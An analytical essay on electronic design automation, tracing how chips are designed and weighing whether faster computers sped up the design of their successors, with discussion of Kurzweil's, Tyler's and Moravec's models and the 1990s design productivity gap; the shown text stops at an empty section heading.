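# Electronic design automation: did computers that design computers speed up progress?

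## How a chip is designed and where computers do the work

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, lay out and check chips and other electronics. Engineers began writing such programs in the 1950s, and today nobody designs a large chip without them. The industry that sells them is small considering how many other industries depend on it. In *The Council on Electronic Design Automation*, De Micheli (2025) put its worldwide business at 11 billion US dollars, or up to 16 billion with services.

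The chips go into computers, and some of those computers run the next round of design software. Case, Correia and colleagues looked back over three decades at IBM in *Design Automation in IBM* (1981) and wrote that the growth of electronic computers "has been made possible by the use of computers themselves". Some writers see this as a feedback loop, in which better computers help design still better computers. Whether the loop sped up progress depends a good deal on which parts of the work computers do.

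### A four-bit adder, from specification to factory

An adder is a convenient circuit to follow because it is tiny and every processor needs one. A four-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 15 and returns their sum. The simplest version chains four one-bit adders. Each adds one pair of bits and passes the carry to the next, the way people add columns on paper. In Cornell University's *ECE 6745 Lab 6*, an exercise from a 2026 course on chip design, students take this circuit through the first half of a set of commercial tools, and in *ECE 6745 Lab 7* they take it through the rest. The labs use a 180-nanometre process node, a generation of manufacturing technology that is more than two decades old. A modern processor goes through much the same steps but has vastly more circuitry.

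Someone first has to specify what the circuit should do. One sentence is enough for the adder. Case and colleagues pointed out that the specification for a whole computer is often informal prose that contains ambiguities. A program cannot check a design against a sentence that has two meanings.

The engineer then writes a register-transfer level (RTL) description, a text that looks much like a program and specifies what the chip does in each clock cycle. The adder needs only a few lines, one of which might set a sum bit to 1 when an odd number of the three incoming bits are 1. For most of EDA's history, people wrote these descriptions almost entirely by themselves. De Micheli reported in 2025 that AI methods could already produce them from informal descriptions, though inexactly.

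Next the engineer simulates the description by running it in software on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Simulation is the most common form of verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what it is meant to do. Two four-bit numbers can pair up in only 256 ways, so the Cornell test tries them all. But two 64-bit numbers can pair up in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways, and circuits with memory add still more cases. A network with *n* inputs and *m* storage elements must handle at least 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations of inputs and stored values correctly. Engineers on real chips can simulate only a sample of the possible cases, so they could always usefully run more.

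Logic synthesis comes next. Software translates the RTL description into a network of logic gates, within limits set by the engineer. In the Cornell exercise, no signal may take more than 1 nanosecond to travel from any input to any output. The tool aims for an adder that meets this limit with as little area and power as possible, rather than the fastest possible adder. Roughly, the program turns the text into generic gates and then swaps these for standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of small gates. In Cornell University's *ECE 6745 Lab 3*, for example, an AND gate becomes a NAND cell followed by an inverter. The output is a netlist, a list of the gates and the connections between them. Cornell tells its students that good chip designers are "always paranoid and never trust their tools", so they run all the tests again on the netlist.

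Place and route gives the adder a physical shape by fixing where each cell sits on the chip and how the wires run between cells. The engineer chooses the outline, here a square with cells filling about 70% of it. The software sets the cells in rows, connects them to power, draws the signal wires on several layers of metal and fills the gaps. In Cornell University's *ECE 6745 Project 1*, students write a small version of this software that moves cells at random and mostly keeps the moves that shorten the wires.

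The length of each wire, and therefore the delay it adds, is known only at this stage. Software recalculates the timing, the engineer repeats the tests with realistic delays, and another program estimates power consumption from how often each wire switched during those tests. Two more checks cover the layout. One tests whether it follows the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire. The other works out which circuit the drawn shapes would form and compares it with the netlist. Cornell University warns that the little adder may fail this comparison because of missing power connections. After a failure, the engineer changes the RTL, the limits or the outline and repeats the process. On a large chip, each round can take hours or days of computing, and this is where a faster computer would most obviously help.

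Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the manufacturer as a file of geometric shapes. McLellan (2010), in *EDAgraffiti*, explains what happens next. The factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines light on it through a patterned mask, washes away part of the coating and treats the silicon or metal through the gaps. It repeats this for each layer. Once chipmakers were using 193-nanometre light to print features much smaller than that, the pattern on the mask could no longer match the pattern they wanted on the chip. Software had to distort each shape so that it would print correctly, which might turn the billion or so shapes on a layer into ten billion.

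### From drawings to a tool industry

Most of these steps are older than the chip. In the early 1950s a computer was a set of cabinets full of separate components, and its design was a stack of drawings. The first engineers to hand over part of the job included Seymour Cray, later famous for supercomputers, and R. N. Kisch, both at Remington Rand Univac in Minnesota. (A reprint dates their paper to about 1954, but the bibliography dblp lists it under a conference of 1956.)

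*A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* describes how Cray and Kisch used a Univac 1103 to help design new machines made of small magnetic switch packages. The designer wrote one logical equation for each package, several hundred to several thousand in all. This took weeks or months, and nobody had seriously tried to automate it. The 1103 then checked that every equation obeyed the rules on timing and numbers of inputs, which usually took several hours and would have taken several weeks by hand. Next, it simulated the unbuilt machine. The designer marked on paper which buttons to press on an imaginary control panel, and the 1103 solved all the equations for each clock cycle and printed the state of the panel's lights. Finally, it assigned the packages to chassis (2,000 packages would fill 12 of them) and printed several hundred pages of wiring lists in a few hours.

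By 1956, computers were doing part of the verification, placement and wiring, but not yet logic synthesis. Besides the gain in speed, Cray and Kisch noticed that a team could complete several rival designs and compare them, because the detailed work took so much less time.

IBM came to the same idea while trying to keep its design records up to date. According to Case and colleagues, the company's 700-series computers had grown too complex for draftsmen's diagrams with handwritten corrections, and in 1958 two engineers wrote a program to track the engineering changes to each product. That December, *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958) described a much larger system, in which 704 and 705 computers kept the design records for the coming 7000 series. An engineer sketched logic on a form with room for 45 blocks, and clerks transferred the sketch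 to punched cards. The computer added it to a master tape, checked it against the design rules, listed the errors and printed a clean diagram. It also worked out the wiring of a typical panel, with 300 to 1,200 connections, in about 20 minutes.

IBM's computer took about three minutes per page to update the record, prepare the diagram and check it. People took two and a half to three hours to code and punch the same page. A computer twice as fast would have saved a minute and a half. IBM therefore gained a lot from having a computer do this work, but at that stage it would have gained almost nothing on these pages from having a faster one. People who argue for the feedback loop sometimes fail to distinguish these two gains.

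Ted Vucurevich of the tool company Cadence remembered drafting boards and hand-cut rubylith, a masking film, as the state of the art for drawing chips in the early 1970s, in an interview for Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). Some firms were already ahead of this. By 1966, James Koford and colleagues at IBM were entering circuit modules on graphical displays and converting them automatically into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, a short entry on early design tools. During the 1970s, Calma and Applicon sold drafting systems that stored a layout as data, but technicians still traced the shapes in by hand from a paper drawing, and people still checked for mistakes by pinning large plots to the wall.

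Engineers ran simulations on the corporate mainframe. Wally Rhines, then at Texas Instruments, told Electronic Design that engineers got nothing done in the last two weeks of a quarter because the finance department needed the machine to close the books. Workstations ended this dependence on the mainframe in the early 1980s. Daisy, Mentor and Valid sold packages that let an engineer draw, simulate and lay out a circuit at one desk, and EDA became an industry. VLSI Technology brought standard cells to market in 1982. Synopsys followed in 1986 with the first versions of Design Compiler, the synthesis program that the Cornell students still use on their adder.

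### The loop, link by link

The feedback loop starts with a faster computer, which can run more simulation and optimization in a day. Engineers use the extra runs to produce a larger design, or a better one of the same size. A factory turns the design into a faster computer, engineers get that computer, and the loop repeats. There is some evidence for each of these steps, but any of them can fail.

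In the 1980s, as workstations became more powerful, Mentor and others began to ship gate-level simulators fast enough for circuits of a reasonable size, according to Electronic Design. A faster computer doesn't speed up design when people are waiting for something else, as with IBM's punched cards.

Extra computing allows larger designs, but how much larger depends on how fast the work grows with circuit size. IBM's engineers recognised early on that the time for fault simulation, which imitates possible manufacturing defects to find tests for them, could rise as the cube of circuit size. A circuit twice as large would then need eight times the computing, and a computer twice as fast could handle a circuit only 26% larger in the same time. Few EDA tasks grow that steeply, and programmers keep finding shortcuts, but design size still doesn't rise in proportion to computing power. Designers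 can also use extra runs to improve quality, as Cray and Kisch's designers did when they compared several complete machines. The gain then depends on how much better the best of several designs is than the first.

Much of the improvement from one generation of computers to the next comes from manufacturing smaller and faster transistors, which a new chip would have even with a mediocre design. The feedback loop of computers helping to design better computers can therefore account for only the part of the improvement that came from design.

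The return of the new machine to the designers is the best documented link. Case and colleagues list which computers ran IBM's design software in each era of its technology:

| Typical large computer of the era | Logic circuits in it | Computers that ran the design software |
|---|---|---|
| 7094 II | 9,000 | 704 and 705 |
| 3033 | 90,000 | 7094 and System/360 |
| 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

The 7094 belongs to a family designed on the 704 and 705, and it went on to help design its own successors. The number of circuits rose about fiftyfold over the three eras. The list shows that computers helped design later computers, but not how much they helped. It gives no design times or team sizes, and we can't tell from it how large the 3081 would have been if IBM's designers had had only older machines.

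### Three meanings of "speeding up"

The claim that computers sped up progress in computers can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It can mean *the same chip sooner*, as when a team finishes a design in 18 months instead of 24. The drop in Cray and Kisch's checking time from weeks to hours is a gain of this kind, but on only one step. If writing the equations took ten weeks and checking them took four, cutting the checking to almost nothing would shorten the two steps together by less than 30%, and further improvements in checking would save almost no more time.

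It can also mean *a bigger chip in the same time*. The team still takes 24 months, but the chip has twice as many transistors. The Computer History Museum describes something like this when it credits the tools of the 1980s with letting design productivity "keep pace with increasing device complexity".

The strongest claim is *a faster rate of improvement in computing as a whole*. Suppose each generation of chips has *g* times as many transistors as the last and arrives *T* years after it. The number of transistors then grows by a factor of *g*^(1/*T*) a year. Under Moore's law, the observation that transistors per chip double about every two years, that is 41% a year. If better tools let engineers keep up with a doubling every two years, growth stays at 41%. It might have slowed badly without the tools, but it has not accelerated. Growth accelerates only if *g* rises or *T* falls. If design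 alone set the schedule and the doubling came every 18 months, growth would rise to 59% a year. But if the next process node arrives every two years whatever the designers do, a team that finishes six months early has to wait for the factory.

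## The view that each generation of computers speeds up the next

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, makes the strongest of these claims, that computing is improving at an increasing rate partly because computers help design computers. He calls the general idea the law of accelerating returns. He argues that the evolution of both species and machines uses the products of one stage to make the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before.

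In a talk that Edge published in the early 2000s, Kurzweil recalled that engineers fifty years earlier had designed the first computers on paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers chose some high-level parameters and software worked out "twelve levels of intermediate design". Kurzweil said that designing a computer "now goes much more quickly". *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes computers as "working out many details of the next generation's design". This fairly describes what happens to the four-bit adder once someone has written its RTL.

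According to AFCEA's *Computer-Aided Design Assumes Greater Burden in Chip Maturation*, a trade article from the late 1990s, processors and design software "have fed each other". Bryan Ackland of Bell Labs told AFCEA that engineers could not have built then-current chips six or seven years earlier, even with the right factories, because the design tools weren't good enough. In *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, a lecture at Purdue University, Raghunathan wrote this loop as a mock program that endlessly repeats one step, using today's computers to design the next generation of chips.

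Kurzweil's comparison favors his view, though, because it compares engineers who had no computer with engineers who had a modern one. The difference includes the one-off gain from having a computer at all. For the loop to continue, designers have to benefit each time they replace their computers with newer ones.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil put the argument into mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. *V* stands for computing power, in calculations per second per unit cost. *W* stands for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *t* for time. Two equations connect them:

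*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power, and this is where the feedback comes in. *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so the solution is

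*W* = *W*₀ e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. Computing power is always *c*₁ times *W*, so it grows exponentially too. Both double every 0.69/(*c*₁*c*₂) years. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.35 per year, that is a doubling about every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

The doubling time in this model never changes, even though all new computing power goes into producing more knowledge. Without this feedback, people adding knowledge at a steady pace would make computing power grow only linearly.

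To get a rising rate, Kurzweil added the resources that people spend on computing, *N*. As computers become cheaper and more useful, people put more into improving them, and Kurzweil assumed that this spending also grows exponentially:

*N* = *c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

The solution is now an exponential inside an exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ exp((*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*))

(*W*₀ is again a constant, though no longer exactly the starting value.) The growth rate of knowledge, *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), itself grows exponentially. Suppose computing power doubles every two years today and resources double every ten years. In ten years computing power would be doubling about every year, and ten years after that about every six months.

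All of this acceleration comes from *N*. If budgets stop growing, the rate of improvement stops rising, however good the design software is. Someone could accept the model and still say that the industry sped up because it hired more people and built more factories. The model also can't separate design from manufacturing, because *W* includes both kinds of knowledge. A better machine for printing chips raises *W*, just as a better synthesis program does.

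The results also depend heavily on the word "proportional". If the growth equation is changed to d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*, knowledge grows exponentially when *a* = 1. With any *a* above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, a result Kurzweil rejects in his appendix because matter and energy appear to be finite. With *a* = ½, knowledge grows only as the square of time, and its percentage growth falls every year. Chip design gives some reason to think *a* might be below 1. Raghunathan told students that even efficient design programs often need computing time that rises faster than circuit size, while the effective speed of computers rises more slowly than circuit size. Designers would then fall behind unless someone found better algorithms.

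### Tyler's wider loop

Tim Tyler, an essayist on machine intelligence, extends the loop well beyond chip design. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, replied that the explosion needs only an intelligent system that can improve itself, and that people together with their machines already form one. "No-one could design a modern CPU without the use of computers," Tyler wrote, and machines are gradually taking over the human part of the work. In a separate talk, Tyler made the same argument about companies, saying that human brains are hard to upgrade but a company can replace them one at a time through automation.

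Tyler applied this to Moore's law in 2008, in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that faster computers would speed up Intel's engineers only slightly. Tyler defended the claim that Moore's law is "a manifestation of an iterative self-improvement process", in which each generation's advances speed up progress towards the next. Tyler conceded that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on productivity inside Intel, but argued that the larger effects are indirect. Intel's chips help the people who write the design software that Intel later uses, the people who design its monitors and keyboards, and the people who put useful material on the internet. Culture and education also improve the engineers.

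This wider loop is more plausible than one that runs only through Intel's design offices, but it is much harder to test because nobody can compare our civilisation with a similar one that had no computers. Engineers can't design a processor without computers, but that doesn't show that better computers bring the next one sooner. Engineers would also struggle to design a processor without electric light, and brighter lamps would not speed up their work.

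Tyler thought that without self-improvement we would see no "steady technological march". The roboticist Hans Moravec had already shown that steady progress doesn't require self-improvement. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that each new piece of knowledge (*W*) multiplies computing power (*V*) instead of adding to it, so that *V* = e^*W*. If a fixed number of people without computers add knowledge at a steady pace, then *V* = e^*t*, which is an ordinary Moore's law with no feedback.

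Moravec then let computers contribute alongside the people, so that d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. This gives *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1), which becomes infinite at *t* = 0 but for a long time before that looks almost the same as the curve without feedback. If computing power starts out doubling every two years, then 14 years before *V* becomes infinite, computers still contribute less than 1% of the growth in knowledge. Moravec considered *V* = e^*W* too optimistic, since new ideas often make old ones obsolete. The example still shows that we can't tell from an exponential curve whether there is a feedback loop, or how strong it is.

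A former Intel employee, addressed as Jed in the same discussion, gave the view better support. Jed, who had spent two years in the company's process engineering area, thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power, which is close to Kurzweil's second equation. Intel couldn't in general use a cluster of many processors in place of faster ones, because software for clusters was hard to write and even harder to change. Jed guessed that with the same designers and the same tolerance for bugs, design cycle time would fall roughly in line with any increase in computing power.

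Jed was speculating in a comment thread and offered no measurements. Jed also said that Intel's actual design cycles had stayed about the same length, because chips had become hundreds of times more complex and designing them used up the extra computing power. The estimate left out any effect on manufacturing, where much of the work is physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up.

### NVIDIA's Vera processor

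The chipmaker NVIDIA announced on 26 July 2026 that it was running chip design software on its own 88-core Vera processor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). NVIDIA is using Vera to help design its next generation of processors, both general-purpose ones and the graphics processors that also run AI. The company calls this a "continuous feedback loop", with "each generation helping build the next".

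Graphics processors and AI already speed up many parts of chip design, but NVIDIA says that simulation, formal verification and some layout work still often depend on fast individual cores. It tested its Vera CPU on two programs. VCS, from Synopsys, simulates designs. Jasper, from Cadence, does formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property instead of trying inputs one by one. Both ran up to 1.5 times as fast on selected workloads. The VCS test used the same number of cores, so its gain didn't come from adding more.

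At 1.5 times the speed, a 12-hour verification run takes 8 hours. This is direct evidence that a new processor can speed up work on its successors. But NVIDIA claimed "up to" 1.5 times, so this is the best case. SiliconANGLE left out "up to" and so reported more than NVIDIA claimed. NVIDIA also didn't name the processor it compared Vera with. To measure how much Vera speeds up the design of its successors, we would want to know the gain over the machines that NVIDIA's designers would otherwise have used.

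The effect on a whole project could be much smaller. Suppose these runs hold up the project for a fraction *f* of its length. Making them 1.5 times as fast removes a third of that time, which shortens the project by a fraction *f*/3. If *f* is 25%, a 24-month project takes 22 months. If *f* is 5%, the team saves about 12 days. NVIDIA published no figure for this fraction or for total project time, staff or cost.

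The team might also choose not to finish earlier. NVIDIA says that engineers could use the extra speed to compare more designs and complete more checks "within the same development window". That gain wouldn't show up in the schedule. (NVIDIA also announced new tools for AI agents that day, and any time those save would be a separate gain.)

### What the view predicts

If faster computers speed up design, projects should get shorter, at least for chips of similar difficulty. Jed remembered design cycles staying the same length, but the chips became much more complex, so the feedback could still have been strong. It could also have been weak, with many more engineers doing the extra work.

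If each generation of computers speeds up the design of the next, the same chip should need fewer engineers each time, and design productivity, usually counted in transistors per engineer-month, should rise. Better algorithms and design reuse (building a chip partly from existing blocks) would also raise productivity, so a rise alone wouldn't show that faster computers were the cause. The most convincing evidence would be a team that got faster machines, kept the same software and methods, and then needed less time or fewer people for a similar chip.

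Kurzweil's version also predicts that the rate of improvement in computing as a whole will rise. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. The equation with growing resources predicts this pattern. But computers that design computers can hardly explain why progress was already faster around 1950, because the first of these decades had no electronic computers, and Cray and Kisch were still pioneers in the mid-1950s.

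Kurzweil's later figures show no sign of the acceleration he predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still holds that each advance makes the next stage easier to design. Yet the book's chart of computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 is a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means roughly constant growth, and he now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, whereas doubling every year would have made it about 260,000 times as much. The 2001 and 2024 figures don't measure quite the same thing, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

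That counts against Kurzweil's claim about computing as a whole. It is weaker evidence about design, since slower progress in the factories could hide gains in design. Tyler's version treats steady progress as the normal result of the loop, so it doesn't need a rising rate. Testing that version requires looking at how long projects took and how many people worked on them.

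## The view that design tools only kept pace with growing chips

Jed remembers that at Intel the chips grew while the design cycles stayed the same length. Many people in the EDA industry believe something similar about the whole business. They agree that computers and software made engineers more productive, but the chips grew at least as fast, so engineers used the gain to handle bigger chips instead of finishing sooner.

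The worry behind this view dates back to the paper that introduced Moore's law. *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast that the most economical chip would go from about 50 components to 65,000 in ten years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, had little doubt that factories could make such chips, but he was less sure when they would be worth the engineering cost. A company could spread that cost over many identical chips or find cheaper ways to engineer large circuits. Moore suggested that "newly devised design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a chip without any special engineering.

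For years the industry mostly spread the cost of each design over many copies of the chip. As Moore recalled in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?* (1979), chipmakers in the late 1960s discussed how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip every week, with perhaps 10 to 100 copies of each. The software for this was slow to arrive. The calculator and the memory chip solved the problem because each sold in large enough numbers for one design to pay for itself. The microprocessor later did the same, since programmers could adapt one design to many uses.

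Design still kept getting more expensive. Moore, by then at Intel, plotted the person-months needed to define, design and lay out a chip, and found that they doubled every two and two-thirds years, or grew about 30% a year. He expected components per chip to double every two years, so components per person-month would rise by only 9% a year. Because wages and computer support costs were also rising, the design cost per component wouldn't fall at all. Few of Intel's new products in 1977 and 1978 came close to the number of components a chip could hold, and the most complex ones tended to be memories. Moore suggested that the industry might have only memory chips to look back on unless it solved its design problem.

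A later column in Electronic Design makes the usual complaint that Moore's law adds complexity to chips faster than anyone can solve the resulting problems with automation, so each generation of chips needs more designers. The column contrasts this with supermarkets, where self-checkout machines put staff out of work.

### The gap of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s the industry quantified the gap between chip complexity and design productivity. William Spencer spoke for SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers had set up in 1987. His chart of the "design productivity crisis" in Spencer and Seitz's *Engines of Progress* (1997) showed chip complexity growing at roughly 60% a year and design productivity at about 20%. The 1997 edition of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* gave more exact figures of 58% a year for transistors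 on a leading-edge chip and 21% for the productivity of processor designers. This design productivity gap meant that the number of designers needed was growing by 30% a year, the same rate that Moore had found for design effort 18 years earlier.

Over ten years the difference becomes enormous:

1.58¹⁰ ≈ 97

1.21¹⁰ ≈ 6.7

97 / 6.7 ≈ 14

The chip has 97 times as many transistors and each engineer designs 6.7 times as many, so the same schedule needs about 14 times the staff. A team of 20 would grow to nearly 290. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming inefficient and hard to manage, and its experts agreed that "a crisis is approaching".

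But the same figures also show a large gain. If productivity rose 6.7-fold, three engineers could have designed the original chip in the time that once took 20. Designing the same chip had become much faster, and this looked like a crisis only because nobody wanted the same chip. We can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from faster computers. The Association expected future gains to come mainly from better computing platforms, algorithms and design methods, but didn't say how much each would contribute.

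A company that can't hire 14 times as many engineers can take longer or fill the chip with parts that need little design. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001) repeats the warning about the gap, though it also credits eight years of better tools and methods with cutting the design cost of one sample chip more than twentyfold. The Semiconductor Industry Association's companion chapter uses a simple model of a chip of fixed size whose design effort stays at 10 person-years. The model assumes that memory takes almost no design effort, because a program called a memory compiler generates it. In 2001, designers could choose nearly any mix of logic and memory. If their productivity rose 42% with each process node, about 95% of the chip would have to be memory by 2016. To keep the freedom they had in 2001, they would need to double their productivity at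 every node.

Companies could also use fewer gates than a chip could hold, and many did. According to Electronic Design's *Think Small*, written as the industry was moving to 90 nanometres, a chip could hold some 100 million gates, but most designs had at most about 10 million. Intel's latest processors had 50 million or more. The same article quotes the 58% and 21% figures and then concludes that EDA tools had "reasonably kept pace with designer needs". These claims are largely compatible, because the tools kept pace with the chips that most people tried to design, which were much smaller than the chips that factories could make.

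Some sources give a smaller gap. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013), by Harry Foster, a verification specialist at the tool company Mentor Graphics, gives the rates in the SEMATECH warning as about 40% and 20% a year. Foster describes the 40% as growth in *manufacturing* productivity, whereas the 58% is growth in the number of transistors on a leading-edge chip. The 40% may come from a manufacturing figure in the 1997 roadmap. The cost of each function on a chip had fallen by 25 to 30% a year, so a dollar bought 33 to 43% more functions each year. The 40% may instead reflect Moore's law with a doubling every two years, while 58% is a doubling every 18 months. The lower rate, about 20% in all these sources, is growth in transistors designed per person-month.

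The choice of growth rates matters a lot. If chip size grows 40% a year and productivity grows 20%, then over ten years chips grow 29-fold and productivity grows 6.2-fold. A team of 20 engineers would have to grow to about 93, which is expensive but manageable.

### Why a faster computer need not save time

Jed said that more complex chips had used up Intel's extra computing power. How much they use up depends on the program. Suppose that its running time grows as the size of the chip, *n*, to some power *a*, and falls in proportion to the speed of the computer, *s*:

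running time ∝ *n*^*a* / *s*

If both the chip and the speed double in a generation, the running time changes by a factor of 2^*a*/2, or 2^(*a*−1). Here is what happens to a run that takes 12 hours today:

| *a* | Change per generation | Change after five generations | The 12-hour run becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 12 hours |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times as long | 5.7 times as long | 68 hours |
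| 2 | twice as long | 32 times as long | 16 days |

Even with *a* = 1, the engineer saves no time, though the chip is 32 times as large after five generations. Saving time would require *a* to be below 1, which is impossible for a program that reads the whole design even once. It would be possible for a program that processed only what had changed since the last run, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called for such tools in 1997.

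The real situation is worse in one way, because effects that engineers used to ignore, such as interference between neighbouring wires, start to matter as transistors shrink, so the software has more to calculate for each gate. It is better in another way, because a shortage of computing power need not delay the chip. Many layout and optimization problems are too hard to solve exactly, as the ITRS explains, so the programs look for good answers instead of the best one. A team short of time can stop the program early and accept a slightly larger or slower circuit.

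Engineers usually handle this by cutting the chip into blocks and running the software on each block separately. With *a* = 1.5, cutting a chip of 100 million cells into 50 blocks of 2 million reduces the total computing about sevenfold, and the blocks can run on 50 machines at once. If engineers keep the blocks at 2 million cells, the total computing grows only in proportion to the number of cells on the chip.

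But then people have to decide where to cut, set limits for each block and fit the results together. Designers from companies including Texas Instruments, ARM, Broadcom and Nvidia discussed this problem at a 2018 Cadence panel, according to SemiWiki. One said they had to keep blocks to 1 to 3 million cells to get acceptable results in an acceptable time, and that dividing up the chip was cumbersome. They wanted blocks of 20 to 30 million. Some already used servers with 40 processors and up to a terabyte of memory, and the jobs were still too slow.

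This is good evidence that faster computers would have saved some human work, since bigger blocks mean fewer cuts. But the saving would have come slowly, because if *a* is 1.5, a computer would have to be about 32 times as fast to handle 20 million cells in the same running time as 2 million.

### Foster's reply

Foster's answer to the whole worry was that the industry "never felt the effects" of the gap. Foster (2021), in *Out of the Verification Crisis*, gives two reasons. Design automation kept improving, and a market grew up in ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and standard interfaces, that companies could buy and use again. (Foster was speaking only of design. He thinks that verification has fallen further and further behind.)

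Others in the tool industry agreed that it had kept up. EEJournal's *Enigmatic EDA* (2007) said that EDA had matched each doubling of gates with an equal boost to productivity for two decades. That would be about 41% a year, twice the rate in the roadmap, and the article gives no measurements to support it. A year earlier, *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP* (McGrath, 2006) reported that a Synopsys executive had told engineers the gap between what the market wanted and what the industry could supply was still growing. Tool companies have reasons to make both claims, since a gap gives customers a reason to buy more tools and closing it reflects well on the tools they already bought. "Never felt" also seems too strong, given that most designs used a tenth of the gates available.

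The figures on design reuse are better. In Siemens' *Part 4*, a 2013 post on an industry survey, Foster compared the make-up of an average chip in 2007 and 2012. New logic had fallen by 34% and blocks bought from outside had risen by 69%. If the bought blocks needed no work, designing a third less new logic for a chip of a given size would raise productivity by about 9% a year over those five years. To close the gap, something had to add 17% a year if the rates were 40% and 20%, or 31% if they were 58% and 21%. Reuse at this pace could have closed about half of the smaller gap and less than a third of the larger one.

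Reused blocks still take work, because engineers have to learn how each block behaves, connect it and check that it works with the blocks around it. The 2001 model from the Semiconductor Industry Association assumes that a designer completes only twice as many gates a year with reused logic as with new logic. The goal in the 1997 roadmap was to raise reuse from 40% of a chip to 90% by 2012. Under the 2001 assumption, that would raise productivity by 45%, and chip growth of 40% a year would cancel the gain in about 13 months. If reuse did close much of the gap, the blocks must have taken much less work to use than the 2001 model assumes.

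Reuse is only partly an example of the feedback loop. Most of the saving comes from not repeating work that somebody else has already done, which doesn't require a faster computer. If computers had stopped improving in 1997, a company could still have bought a processor core instead of designing one, but it would have struggled to simulate and lay out a chip with hundreds of such blocks. Synthesis also makes reuse easier, because software can translate the RTL of an old block into gates for a new process node. The Semiconductor Industry Association called synthesis key to reuse for much the same reason.

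The loop seems to deserve credit for making large assemblies of blocks possible, but not for the design work that the blocks save. Tyler would credit the loop with both, since the blocks come from earlier design work and go into later designs. That is a reasonable use of the word "feedback", but by that definition any industry that reuses its old designs has the same loop.

### Transistors per engineer-month

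The measure of design productivity used so far, transistors per engineer-month, can rise even when engineers do no more design work. Take a chip with 10 million transistors of logic and 10 million of memory. Its successor keeps the logic and has 50 million transistors of memory, which a compiler generates in hardly any extra time. By this measure, the team's productivity has tripled, although its engineers do the same work as before. Copying processors has the same effect. In the survey behind Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* (2017), 49% of chip designs had two or more processors on the chip and 16% had eight or more. Where these are copies, eight processors take little more design work than one.

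In the same slides, Foster reports a much larger increase in design productivity, five orders of magnitude since 1985, based on the number of transistors produced and the number of electronic engineers. This measure counts every copy of every chip, so making more of an existing memory chip would raise "design productivity" without any new design work. Growth of 21% a year for 30 years gives about a 300-fold increase, and much of the difference between that and Foster's 100,000-fold presumably comes from manufacturing more copies.

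The most direct test of the measure comes from Numetrics, a firm that helped chip companies compare their projects. Its *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000) plots the number of transistors in each of a set of designs against the person-weeks spent on it. Transistor count explained only about 10% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.105), and many large designs took much less work than many small ones. One reason is that 100,000 transistors of mostly analog circuitry typically take far more effort than 100,000 of mostly digital circuitry.

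Numetrics then used its own unit, the "normalized transistor", which adjusts for circuit type, timing limits, amount of reuse and other factors. This explained 52% of the variation. However, Numetrics was selling the unit and kept the formula secret. It also defined complexity as whatever takes engineering effort, so if it chose the weights to fit past projects, a better match with effort would be expected. The poor result for plain transistor counts is more believable, because anyone with the same records could check it.

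The Numetrics comparison doesn't refute the SEMATECH gap, because it covered very different chips, while the roadmap's 21% is for processors over many years. A measure that works badly for comparing a radio chip with a processor may still be decent for comparing a processor with its predecessor. But processors changed too. More memory and more copying make productivity growth look too high, while the extra analysis that each smaller transistor needs makes it look too low, and nobody has shown which error is larger.

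The people who worked on the roadmap knew their figures were shaky. Howard (1998), who ran a research laboratory at Lucent Technologies, wrote in *Design and test* that the industry's measures of design were "still rudimentary" and that many companies were unwilling to reveal how much their designs cost or how long they took. He contrasted this with lithography, the printing of patterns onto the chip, where everyone knew the yields and the rules for line widths. Small errors in these growth rates compound quickly. If productivity grew at 25% a year rather than 21%, the leading-edge chip would have needed 10 times the staff after a decade instead of 14 times.

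## The view that the feedback is real but weak

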